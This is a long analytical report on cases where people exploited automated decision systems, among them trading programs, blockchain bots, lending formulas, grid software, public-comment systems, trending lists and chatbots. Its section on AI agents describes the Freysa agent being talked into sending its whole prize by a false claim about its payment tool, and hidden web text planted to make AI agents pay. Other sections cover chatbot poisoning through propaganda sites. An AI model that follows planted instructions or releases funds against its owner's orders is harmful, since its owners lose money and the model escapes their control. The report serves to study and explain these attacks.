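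In Colombia, the harm depends on whose scores the officials lowered. In a 1993 survey, people at the cut-off lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for purchasing power, compared with $36 for people who scored 25 or less and $682 for those who scored 75 or more. A family just above the line was still very poor, and Camacho and Conover accept that lowering its score could have done good. But the money could have gone to families whose true scores were below the line, and politicians had reason to favour supporters over the neediest. We can't tell from the census records how often politicians did this, because the records contain the false answers instead of the true ones.

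## Documented financial cases

By late November 2007, Peder Veiby, a business student in Norway, had found a way to make a brokerage's pricing program sell him shares and then buy them back at a higher price. Svend Egil Larsen, a professional day trader who did not know him, discovered the same weakness and was using it by January 2008. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reported that people around the world celebrated the pair for beating a machine. An Oslo court convicted both of market manipulation.

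### Timber Hill's pricing program

The program belonged to Timber Hill, part of the US firm Interactive Brokers. Timber Hill was a market maker, meaning it offered to both buy and sell the same shares all day. It set its selling price slightly above its buying price and aimed to profit from the difference. Its program followed fixed rules and did not learn from its losses.

After each trade, the program moved both of its prices by itself. Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, explains that it did so however few shares the other side had traded, and even if the other side had taken only part of what was on offer. Veiby and Larsen noticed this by watching the program's orders. They then used it in three stages:

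1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's normal price.
2. They made a series of much smaller purchases, and the program raised its prices after each one.
3. They sold all the shares back to the program at the higher price.

They also did the reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back cheaply.

To see why this was profitable, suppose the program initially offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 101, and moves both prices by one krone after every trade.

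| What the trader does | Price per share | The program then buys at | The program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Buys 10 shares, four times | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 104 | 106 |
| Sells 1,000 shares | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Sells 40 shares | 103 | 102 | 104 |

The trader spends 105,140 kroner and receives 108,120, a profit of 2,980. The trader loses 20 kroner on the small purchases, but they raise the sale price of the large block by 4,000. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, the four purchases of 10 shares would have raised the share price by only 0.04 kroner, and the trader would have lost 960 kroner on the block.

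The trick worked only in shares that few people traded, because other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the pattern. Veiby and Larsen chose the shipping companies Odfjell and Wilh. Wilhelmsen and the energy company Hafslund, and usually finished within a few minutes. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 episodes, which earned him 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, and Larsen with 30, which earned him about 156,000, for an overall average of roughly 5,500 kroner per episode. TradeWinds put their gains at $50,000, close to the 270,000 kroner the trial court ordered them to give up.

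This is the clearest early case of control. The two men knew what the program would do, repeatedly made it do so, and earned a net profit. They sometimes lost money, but Norges Høyesterett states that they profited in most of the charged episodes. Prosecutors chose which episodes to charge, so the 72 may not include every attempt.

The Oslo stock exchange's surveillance software soon raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 trading in Odfjell became so erratic that the exchange halted it. In October 2010 the trial court gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. Their defence, as Finextra summarised it, was that they had worked out how the program would react, but that this did not amount to manipulation.

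### Why the Norwegian court acquitted

On 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. Even the majority thought that the men's conduct fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because the small purchases suggested demand that did not exist and produced artificial prices. Those prices lasted only minutes, but the judges thought this made no difference. They cited a ruling by the EU's top court about a trader who had held a share price at 73 euros for one second, during which he bought 4,350 shares that he could soon sell at about 80.

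The majority acquitted because Norwegian courts can exempt conduct that fits the words of a criminal law but that legislators did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, gave several reasons for doing so here:

- Expert witnesses and many people in the market considered the method acceptable.
- The men traded openly and gave no false information.
- They were small traders who did little damage. Because they usually left some of the cheaper shares unsold, the experts thought that other traders had not taken the price changes as a sign of the shares' real value.
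- They made the market work better, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

Webster also argued that a firm may sensibly choose a simple program and accept that others will sometimes profit from its flaws, since a better program could cost more than the losses. On that view, criminal law should be slow to stop other investors from adapting to a program's behavior. She found the case close and said she had some doubt about her conclusion.

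Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price just to profit from it. If the men had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the financial regulator. He also suspected that others had suffered, because an executive at the bank DnB NOR had complained to the exchange that swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's derivatives.

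Tønder's best point is that a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, while the program carried on for months because nobody responsible for it noticed. Its fixed behaviour also allowed the men to control it. A program that changed its response after a few losses would have been much harder to exploit, though the men might then have had a new pattern to learn.

### Baited bots on Ethereum

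In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions). The traders' bots ran "sandwich attacks", in which, as Insurance Journal explains, a bot finds someone else's pending purchase, buys first, and sells as soon as that purchase pushes the price up. Judging from accounts of the case, the bots followed programmed strategies and did not learn from data.

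According to prosecutors, the brothers spent months studying what the bots would buy. They also set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the ledger. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes what they did when the network picked one of their validators to add a block:

1. They announced a large purchase of a rarely traded cryptocurrency as bait.
2. The bots ordered $25 million of the same cryptocurrency, expecting to sell it at a profit straight after the brothers' purchase.
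3. The brothers sent an invalid signature to MEV-Boost, software that most validators use to obtain blocks. The software should have kept the block's contents hidden until they could no longer change them, but a flaw made it reveal them early.
4. They replaced their purchase with a sale, so the bots bought the brothers' cryptocurrency and then had nobody to sell it to.

The bait alone would have lost the brothers money, because the bots would have sandwiched their purchase as usual. To profit, the brothers needed both predictable bots and a fault in someone else's software. A bot owner who tested only his own program would have missed this danger.

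David Yakira, whose company ran some of the bots, testified that he went to bed with $14 million and woke up with nothing. His bots proposed more than 10,000 transactions a day, so no employee could have reviewed each one.

The brothers chose the trade in advance, got three traders' bots to make it, and made a large profit. This meets the definition of control, except that one success doesn't show how often the method would work. The brothers could not have repeated it for long, because the developer of MEV-Boost fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

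### The brothers' mistrial and acquittal

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes. Wire fraud requires deception, so the prosecutors argued that the bait was a false promise to buy and that the invalid signature was a lie to the software. The defence replied that someone who proposes a transaction makes no promise about what else a block will contain, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service for the brothers to break. The network, however, imposed a financial penalty for the invalid signature. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether that penalty worked like a rule, and a defence lawyer answered that it was only a disincentive.

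The jury could not agree, and Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. One juror told reporters that the jurors agreed about the facts but struggled to apply the law. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but it never took place. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. She ruled that the trial evidence showed no material misrepresentation (a false statement that mattered to the outcome). She added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Her ruling did not address whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law.

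The brothers had put false information into the data they sent with their signature, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that it did not affect how the software behaved. The flaw would have revealed the block anyway, so the false information deceived no one. Under fraud law, it matters whether someone relied on a lie, but an attacker who controls a program by exploiting a bug may not need to lie.

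### Borrowing against an inflated price

Mango Markets was a blockchain-based lending and trading service that let users borrow against the value of their accounts. A fixed formula calculated that value from current prices on several exchanges. The formula used no machine learning, and no employee approved the loans.

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg manipulated the price that the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets used to value his collateral. He opened two accounts and used one to sell the other a very large bet that MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token, would rise. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's prices. Its price rose about thirteenfold in half an hour, so the account holding the bet appeared to be worth a huge amount. Mango's formula let him borrow about $110 million against it, nearly everything other customers had deposited. The price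 then collapsed, leaving Mango with almost worthless collateral. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement with Mango's users.

Like Veiby and Larsen, he made real trades at real prices, so a check for false data would have found nothing wrong. His losses on the tokens he bought were part of the cost of the attack. Because the formula was public, he could calculate in advance how much he could borrow. He controlled the lending decision, though this was again only a single attempt.

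A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud and threw out the other convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. DL News reports that the judge acquitted him of fraud partly because he had exploited a flaw in Mango's design and Mango had no terms forbidding what he did. Prosecutors appealed.

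The Peraire-Buenos' lawyers cited that acquittal as a precedent. Prosecutors replied that the cases differed because MEV-Boost, according to its published specifications, was designed to stop validators from changing blocks. They also pointed to the rapid repair as evidence that nobody had intended the software to work the way the brothers used it.

### False headlines

People who post false news usually can't choose a trade as precisely. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's account in 2013 could expect a false report of an injured president to lower share prices. The hoax was a case of biasing because they could not know how far prices would fall, which programs would sell, or how long the hoax would last. In 2016 US prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army over the hoax and other hacks, but did not accuse them of trading on it.

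Trading firms keep their methods secret, so it is unknown whether the programs that sold that day used learned models. Some firms used software that had learned from past articles how to score news, but a much simpler program could have sold because "explosion" appeared next to "White House". Other programs may have ignored the news and sold because prices were falling.

The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 also biased the market, although it may have been an honest mistake. Two days later, on 9 April, President Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, so an investor who bought on the false news and held on would have made a profit.

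A false report about Farmland Partners, a US company that owns farmland, shows how someone can profit from misinformation. In 2018 an online article alleged that the company had made up earnings equal to 310% of the previous year's total. The share price fell by more than 40% in a day. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* reports that people behind the article had bet before publication that the share price would fall. In a legal settlement with the company, the author later acknowledged that the article contained false allegations.

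This was also biasing, because they had chosen the direction of the price change and arranged to profit from it, but had not chosen its exact size. The article may have fooled people more than programs. Austin Moss, who studied such articles with other researchers, thinks investors often act before checking a claim because they want to be faster than everyone else. Moss and Betty Liu also found that writers of fake articles prefer companies with complicated accounts and publish more in the days before an earnings announcement, when uncertainty is highest.

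### A conviction for spoofing

Michael Coscia, a trader in New Jersey, made about $1.4 million in less than three months of 2011 by spoofing markets for copper, currencies and other goods. He used software he had hired a programmer to write. To sell at a high price, the software placed a small genuine order to sell and much larger false orders to buy, which it cancelled once other traders had paid the higher price. It then did the reverse to buy back cheaply. The whole cycle could take less than a second.

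On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The 0.08% was important evidence that he had never wanted the large trades. The 36% is a better measure of his control over the market. Most of his small orders went unfilled, and other traders would have filled some of them without any spoofing, so he biased the market rather than controlling it. He could still make a lot of money because he repeated the trick thousands of times at very little cost.

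Coscia's victims were human traders and other firms' trading programs. The number of those programs that used learned models is not public. Even a well-designed program could lose money to him, because a large order is usually a sign of demand, and a program that ignored all large orders would miss real information.

A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, in the first US criminal trial under a 2010 law against spoofing. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017. That law specifically bans placing orders on these markets with the intention of cancelling them, so prosecutors did not have to rely on a general fraud law, which they had to use against the Peraire-Bueno brothers. Unlike Coscia, Veiby and Larsen completed the trades they offered to make.

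### Enron and California's electricity market

Enron's traders profited from rules that California's grid operator had published. Power companies told the operator in advance how much electricity they planned to send along each line. When those plans exceeded a line's capacity, the operator's software calculated the cheapest way to relieve the congestion. The operator charged companies that wanted to send power in the congested direction and paid companies that would send it the other way. The software was an optimiser with known rules and was not trained on past cases.

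In May 1999 the Enron trader Timothy Belden tested the system by scheduling 2,900 megawatts on a line that could carry only 15. The software accepted the schedule anyway and treated the line as congested. Prices rose elsewhere in the state as buyers looked for other supplies. The state's electricity exchange investigated, and Enron settled for $25,000.

Enron later developed a scheme that its traders called Death Star. They scheduled power against the direction of congestion, which earned a payment for relieving it. They then scheduled the same power back to its starting point on lines outside the operator's area. The software recorded only the first half of this loop, so Enron appeared to have relieved the congestion even though it had not moved any electricity.

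Suppose the payment is $50 per megawatt-hour and the return route costs $10. By scheduling 100 megawatts around the loop for an hour, the company collects $5,000, pays $1,000 and keeps $4,000, without running a power plant. The operator needed data from neighbouring grids. A better optimiser would not have helped, because it would have used the same incomplete information.

When a line was congested, Enron could largely predict what the software would pay, which is close to control. But its traders still had to forecast congestion, and there is no public count of their failed attempts. Belden pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2002 and later received two years' probation. By then Enron had collapsed, mainly because of accounting fraud.

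### AI agents that hold money

Timber Hill's program, the Ethereum bots, Mango's formula and California's software all followed rules that people had written. An AI agent run by a language model is harder to predict, but an attacker can try to manipulate it by sending it messages.

In November 2024 the developers of an AI agent called Freysa made a public game of manipulating it. They gave it a cryptocurrency wallet, instructed it never to release the money, and invited people to pay a fee to try to make it do so. After 481 attempts had failed, a player told the agent that its tool for sending money was really for accepting it, then offered a contribution. The agent used the tool and sent him the whole prize, worth about $47,000.

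This is a real case of someone manipulating a learned model into making a payment, and one of the few with a complete count of attempts. Only one of 482 attempts succeeded, about 0.2%, which is far short of control over the model. The winner profited only because the other players' fees funded most of the prize. The developers kept part of each fee, so the players together spent more than he received. A thief who found an unprotected agent with no entry fee could try as often as he liked.

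In March 2025, a hacker stole 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, from another agent, aixbt, which posted about cryptocurrency on X. Its operator said that the hacker had broken into the control panel and queued replies telling the agent to send the money. The hacker had taken over the channel that the agent's owner used to give it orders, so even an agent that followed its owner's instructions perfectly would have made the payment. This makes the theft different from the previous case, though the two looked alike at first.

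Attackers have also begun using prompt injection outside the laboratory, planting instructions for any AI agent that reads them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. The text is evidence that people are attempting the attack, but not that any agent has paid.

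### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of Binance's AI tools helped them get in, but most of the attack was ordinary hacking. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the company's published account.

| Date | What happened | Part played by AI |
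|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded infected software | No AI needed for the infection |
| September | A fake employer interviewed a second engineer and gave him a coding test that contained malware | No AI needed |
| 20 October | The attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third | Binance's own AI tool |
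| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets sent them the money | No AI needed |

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer downloaded the infected software in June while trying to install an AI coding tool. The lure involved AI, but an advertisement for any popular program could have worked as well. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and changed his passwords. By then the attackers had learned what work he and his colleagues did, so they knew whom to approach next.

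Ori Segal, the head of a security company, draws the same distinction in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the attack was new because the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use, while the fake recruiter, malware and stolen credentials were familiar methods. He calls it the first large incident on public record in which attackers used a victim's own AI like this. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his account of the attack's steps agrees with Binance's.

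The attackers reached the AI tool through the computer of an employee who was allowed to use it, so they may not have had to manipulate the tool itself. A tool with access to many other employees' computers could do great harm while working as intended. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Limiting the tool's access would help whether or not someone had manipulated the model.

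The attackers did control the wallets. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and other currencies followed. The attackers gained this control by taking over the computers, which Manheim calls goal co-option. The case shows how much a thief can gain from access to a decision system, but it provides almost no evidence about how easily an outsider could mislead a model.

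*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US law enforcement agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies responsibility. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and that Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. That left the thieves with up to $3.45 billion, if they could turn it into ordinary money before exchanges blocked it.

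## Documented manipulation of public consultations, trending lists and chatbots

When someone manipulates a political system, investigators often find the false comments, posts or articles, and sometimes learn who paid for them. They then have to work out whether any official or voter acted differently as a result.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all online content equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*.

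The broadband industry paid for 8.5 million of the fake comments to the FCC. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on them, or about 49 cents each. The coalition hired six marketing companies to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of the companies made up the responses instead, according to James's report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The comments used real people's names and personal details without their consent, according to Law & Crime.

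James found no evidence that the providers had direct knowledge of the fraud, although Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that they ignored warning signs. If they really didn't know, Goodhart's law also applied to them, because they wanted public support, measured it by the number of comments, and got comments that didn't reflect it.

Three of the marketing companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, slightly more than the whole campaign cost. But James concluded that the providers, who had much more to gain from the repeal, had not broken New York law. Such settlements may deter contractors, but they give the contractors' clients little reason to check future comments.

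The fake comments made the totals useless as a measure of public opinion, which is spoiling. The totals mostly reflected how many comments the forgers had submitted. The industry's 8.5 million fakes all favoured repeal, but roughly 9.5 million others came from elsewhere, and some of those opposed it.

The FCC did repeal the rules, but the campaign's comments may have made the repeal easier to defend without affecting whether it happened. According to Fortune (2021), internal documents described the campaign's goal as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests that he already wanted it.

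### Comments written with AI

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 its board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, and more than 20,000 comments opposed them. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In the same investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, the newspaper also named Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who took credit for the campaign, partly in a sponsored article. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) says nobody has established who paid for the campaign.

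It is also unclear how many of the comments were false. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or knew nothing about the message. That would be alarming if only five people replied, but if 100 did, the three could have been mistaken or forgotten a click. Some senders may have agreed with the message and let the software write it for them, much like signing a form letter.

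According to Canary Media, the Los Angeles Times said the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board. One member changing sides would have produced a tie, so any influence could have mattered. But board members also hear from manufacturers, gas companies and residents worried about the cost of a new boiler, and some of the seven who voted against the rules may have opposed them from the start. The unusual number of comments is good evidence that the board noticed them, but much weaker evidence that they decided the vote.

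California lawmakers have since asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica (2026). A separate CleanTechnica article (2026) describes a Sierra Club organiser's complaint about what appears to be another AI campaign against clean-air rules that used residents' names without their consent.

In both the FCC and South Coast cases, the comments were meant to influence people. Some financial regulators in the Cambridge survey already use AI to analyse consultation responses, so a manipulator could target the AI as well, but the survey did not cover bodies like the FCC or an air district.

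### Fake trends on Turkish Twitter

Twitter, now called X, shows users a list of trends, the topics its software judges to be currently popular. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that people in Turkey were selling places on this list. (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.) A seller made many accounts they controlled post a client's slogan at about the same time, then deleted the posts, usually within minutes. Twitter's software counted the posts without checking whether they still existed. In about 71% of the cases where the timing was known precisely, the sellers had deleted every post before the slogan reached the list, so anyone who clicked on it saw no sign of the fake activity.

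To study the sellers' methods, Elmas and colleagues created a new account and signed it up to a scheme that offered free followers and took over members' accounts. Over the next six months, the account automatically posted 563 tweets containing random dictionary words, which made them easy to recognise. The researchers then searched for the same pattern in a public archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions.

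Researchers found 32,895 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, promoted by more than 108,000 accounts. In a test on hand-labelled trends, their detector raised no false alarms and missed about 1% of the fakes. But the labellers had looked for random words, as the detector does, so the test doesn't measure how many fakes made in other ways the detector would miss.

The sellers aimed for the top of the list, where most users would see their slogans. The table shows the average daily share of trends in the summer of 2019 that the researchers identified as fake.

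| List | Share of top 5 | Share of top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

In Turkey, the share of the top five peaked at 68.4%, four days before Istanbul voted again for its mayor in a rerun election.

Elmas and colleagues estimate that about 95% of attacks got their slogan onto the list. This is the strongest evidence of control in any of the political cases, because the sellers chose the result in advance and almost always got it. They also stayed in business for years, which suggests that the business was profitable. The estimate may be somewhat high, since a small failed attack could easily leave no trace in a 1% sample.

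Political parties were a minority of the clients. Of 6,566 fake trends in 2019, about a third advertised betting sites and other illicit services, 19% appealed to the government for things such as jobs or pardons, and 12% were about parties or candidates. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans each for the ruling party and its main rival. The researchers concluded that the sellers were independent businesses that worked for anyone.

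Twitter could not simply ban all the accounts, because many belonged to real people. In a sample of 1,031, almost half appeared to have owners who still used them normally but had lost partial control of them. The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019, and it acknowledged the problem. When they wrote again in June 2020, it promised to pass their report to the right team. By July 2020 Twitter had suspended about a quarter of the accounts, but the sellers had replaced earlier groups of accounts and could do so again. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

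Elmas and colleagues suggested that Twitter penalise a topic for each deleted post. Sellers could respond by leaving their posts up, but users could then report the posts as spam, and the owners of the hijacked accounts would be more likely to notice them.

Many advertisements that reached the list attracted attention only from the fake accounts, but others spread widely. In September 2018 sellers put a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" on the list, and it started a national controversy. Real people replied angrily to the apparent demand, which was fake. Several academic studies then treated the slogan as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

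The political effects are harder to see. Before the Istanbul rerun, government supporters used fake trends to accuse the opposition candidate, Ekrem İmamoğlu, of stealing votes. He won, but that doesn't rule out an effect, since he might have won by more without those slogans, and sellers had also promoted slogans in his favour.

### The Pravda network and its intended readers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for "truth". It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, argue that the network publishes for chatbots rather than people. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American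 propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The enormous output fits this explanation but does not prove it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sites as aggregators that translate and republish material from other pro-Kremlin sources. Bulk republishing costs little, and it could also be meant to attract search engines or impress the network's funders. Dougan's remark is evidence that a propagandist had the idea, but not that the people running Pravda built it for that purpose.

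A false article can reach a chatbot's answer through the training data, which is poisoning, or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering, which is closer to evasion. The article can also pass through a more respectable source first. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites.

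### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to Shumlianskyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). A month later, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim.

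Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots lacked good sources rather than being successfully manipulated. They blame data voids, which are topics that reliable publishers have hardly covered. For example, many news organisations have examined the claim that the US is developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but few have written about whether the Pentagon supervises exactly 13 such laboratories in Armenia. A chatbot that searches for the Armenian claim may find only pages by the people who made it up. The 34 answers that cited a Pravda site fit this pattern.

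| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that the media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

An auditor can make the same chatbot appear to confirm false claims often or rarely by choosing different questions. For example, if a chatbot confirms 2% of false claims on well-covered topics and 60% of those in data voids, the audit's result can fall anywhere between 2% and 60%, depending on the mix of questions.

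| Share of questions about data voids | False claims confirmed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 5% | 4.9% |

None of these results is wrong, but an audit can show how often people get false answers only if its mix of questions resembles what people actually ask. No audit has established what that mix is.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no and a list of sources, which encourages the chatbot to check the claim. A question that assumes the claim is true, such as why a politician did something he never did, encourages it to answer as if the claim were true. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and of counting answers that repeated a claim only to warn that it was false. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring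 rules, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these choices added to the 33%.

Their own evidence also has gaps. They argue that if Russia had successfully planted material in the models, Pravda citations should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But a model doesn't normally cite its training data, so counting links only shows what the chatbot found by searching. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never cited a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations and rarely endorsed the false claims. The links therefore can't explain most of the errors.

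The two explanations are also compatible. A newly invented story always starts in a data void, because nobody else has had a reason to write about it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda deliberately targets such gaps, since it republishes popular and obscure stories alike. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps without targeting them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, so the remaining dispute is largely about intent and how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

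### Newer audits

Web search seems to have made chatbots more likely to repeat recent falsehoods. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and links the rise to their use of live searches. These figures cover false news in general, not only Russian propaganda. One of the claims, that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, came from a fake news report with an AI-generated imitation of his voice. Euronews reported that six chatbots repeated it as fact and several linked to Pravda sites.

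Blocking the network's sites may not be enough. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began using the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead. Copilot can't have stopped completely, because Alyukov and colleagues got their 28 Copilot answers with Pravda links on 22 April.

In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Miller's *AI Manipulation* puts the number of answers at 3,000. About one in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the questions were leading and that the results are no evidence that Russia designed the sites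 to fool AI. The second objection is fair, but the models gave false answers whether or not the sites were designed for that purpose.

The highest figure comes from a test made up entirely of data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but hardly anywhere else. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that came with a warning. Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 34%.

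| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one Russian organisation | Supporting or strengthening the claim | 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Data voids only | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
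| Global Disinformation Index | Data voids only | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

In the same test, the researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the searches for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the false claim about equally often, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the list, but the result suggests that other sites carry the same stories.

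Mistral's answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked it eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, it sometimes answered yes, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and sometimes found no evidence for it. A propagandist who fills a data void can therefore bias the answers but can't be sure that any particular user will get the false one.

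Some reports measure whether chatbots cite state propaganda outlets or give access to them, rather than whether they endorse the propaganda. According to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found that 57% of answers about global conflicts cited state-aligned media, but an answer can cite a source to dispute it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots give users access to banned Russian outlets, which they can do without endorsing anything. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots directly on false narratives, and they mostly pushed back. The AI summaries above search results pushed back less often, but still more often than not.

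### From a changed output to a changed decision

Researchers can repeat a question to a chatbot or search an archive for deleted tweets, but they can't rerun the South Coast vote without the 20,000 comments. To estimate the comments' effect, they would need to know how each board member had planned to vote before the comments arrived, and a member who changed sides may not want to admit that a campaign that used other people's names influenced them.

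The people most willing to talk about a campaign's influence often have a reason to exaggerate it. A consultant who takes credit for defeating a rule may attract future clients, and the rule's supporters would rather blame fake comments than accept that they lost the argument. Alyukov and colleagues note that people running Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets, so a claim of success would be weak evidence even if it came from a leaked Russian document.

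Platforms hold some of the missing information. Elmas and colleagues could not measure how many people engaged with a fake trend, because public counts of likes and retweets are easy to fake. Twitter could have compared users who saw a slogan with similar users who did not. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish summary data on how people use chatbots, which could reveal how often users ask about data voids. Researchers would still have to find out whether the people who had probably read a false answer believed it, and whether it changed how they voted.

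## What law and supervision cover and what policy could change

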